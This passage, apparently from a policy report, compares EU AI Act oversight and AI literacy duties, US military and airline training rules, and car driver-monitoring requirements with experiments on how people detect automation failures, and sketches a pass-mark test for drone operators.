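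| The same two articles | High-risk AI built into certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The oversight articles will not cover many of the machines that people physically work with. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the amended Act's first chapter, shows that the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes and applies only a few of its provisions to high-risk AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I. Articles 4, 14 and 26 are not among those provisions.

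Section B covers cars and aircraft, including drones, and Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment also moved machinery there. So even if the search drone's AI counted as a high-risk safety component, Article 26 would not require a fire service to assign a competent operator, though it would require this of an employer that used AI to rank job applicants.

The arguments for this arrangement are that aviation and road regulators know their machines better than lawmakers writing a general AI law can, and that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules. The 2024 Act also required the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on design, into account when it writes rules for some of these products. The duty to assign trained people is in Article 26, in a different part of the Act, so it depends more on each industry's own rules.

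The weaker wording of Article 4, "support" instead of "ensure", probably matters less for catching errors than what a course teaches. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A company could meet even the original duty with a general course on how AI works. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned more about how a writing assistant worked accepted more of its faulty suggestions.

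### How the rules compare with the experiments

| Rule or programme | Who learns | How it treats failures |
|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | Operators and commanders | They must understand limitations, but no clause requires practice with failures |
| Fort Carson exercises | Soldiers | Real technical problems, with no planned failures reported |
| US extended envelope training | Airline pilots | They practise with unreliable airspeed and full stalls |
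| California's notice | Car buyers | The notice describes limitations |
| China's trial guidelines | Robotaxi safety staff | They must be able to take over in an emergency |
| EU Article 4 | Staff who use AI | They learn about risks in general |
| EU Articles 14 and 26 | People who oversee high-risk AI | They must be able to notice unexpected behaviour |

The airline rule fits the experiments best. In the spacecraft study by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen failures during practice were far better at noticing the next one than students who had only been warned. Pilots who have flown a simulator with false airspeed readings have experienced the failure, whereas a notice in a new car or a general course on AI only warns people.

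That comparison is limited because the experiments measured performance minutes or days after training, while the rules have to work for years. Few of the experiments involved the professionals the rules cover. The evidence for adding failures to a course is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of failures.

None of these rules requires trainees to prove that they can predict when a system will fail. The EU's Article 14 comes closest, since an overseer who can notice unexpected behaviour must have some idea of what to expect. But Article 14 only requires the provider to make this possible, and an organisation could satisfy Article 26 with a certificate of attendance unless a regulator or court demanded more.

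A direct test would be practical for a machine with a narrow task. A fire service could show an operator 20 recordings of the drone in different rooms, stop each one before the result is clear, and ask her whether she would leave the drone in control. If half the recordings call for a takeover and the pass mark is 16, someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, while an operator who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. An operator who is right 80% of the time has only a 63% chance, so the service would have to decide whether 80% is good enough before choosing the pass mark.

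Regulators have reasons not to write such a test into law. The test needs recordings of real failures, which a new system may not have, and it goes out of date when the software changes. A manufacturer that chose the recordings could choose easy ones. It is also unclear which 20 cases would be representative for an office assistant used for hundreds of tasks. A rule could instead require each organisation to test predictions on its own most dangerous tasks, repeat the test after major updates, and let people who know the work decide the content.

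Fewer rules specify what a machine must detect about a person, but EU road safety rules do. Since July 2026, new cars in the EU have had to warn drivers who look down for about 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or more, or 6 seconds at lower speeds. EU rules also require a drowsiness warning, which manufacturers must test with human participants. Regulators can therefore require a machine's estimate of a person's state to be accurate.

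These warnings cover a driver's attention and tiredness. The rules for them don't require the car to estimate whether she understands the assistance system or how well she could take over on an icy road. None of the other rules in the table requires the machine to train with people or to have an accurate model of what they know. The Department of Defense's guidebook does list a machine's failure to anticipate its teammates as a risk, so a tester who follows it has a reason to check for that failure.
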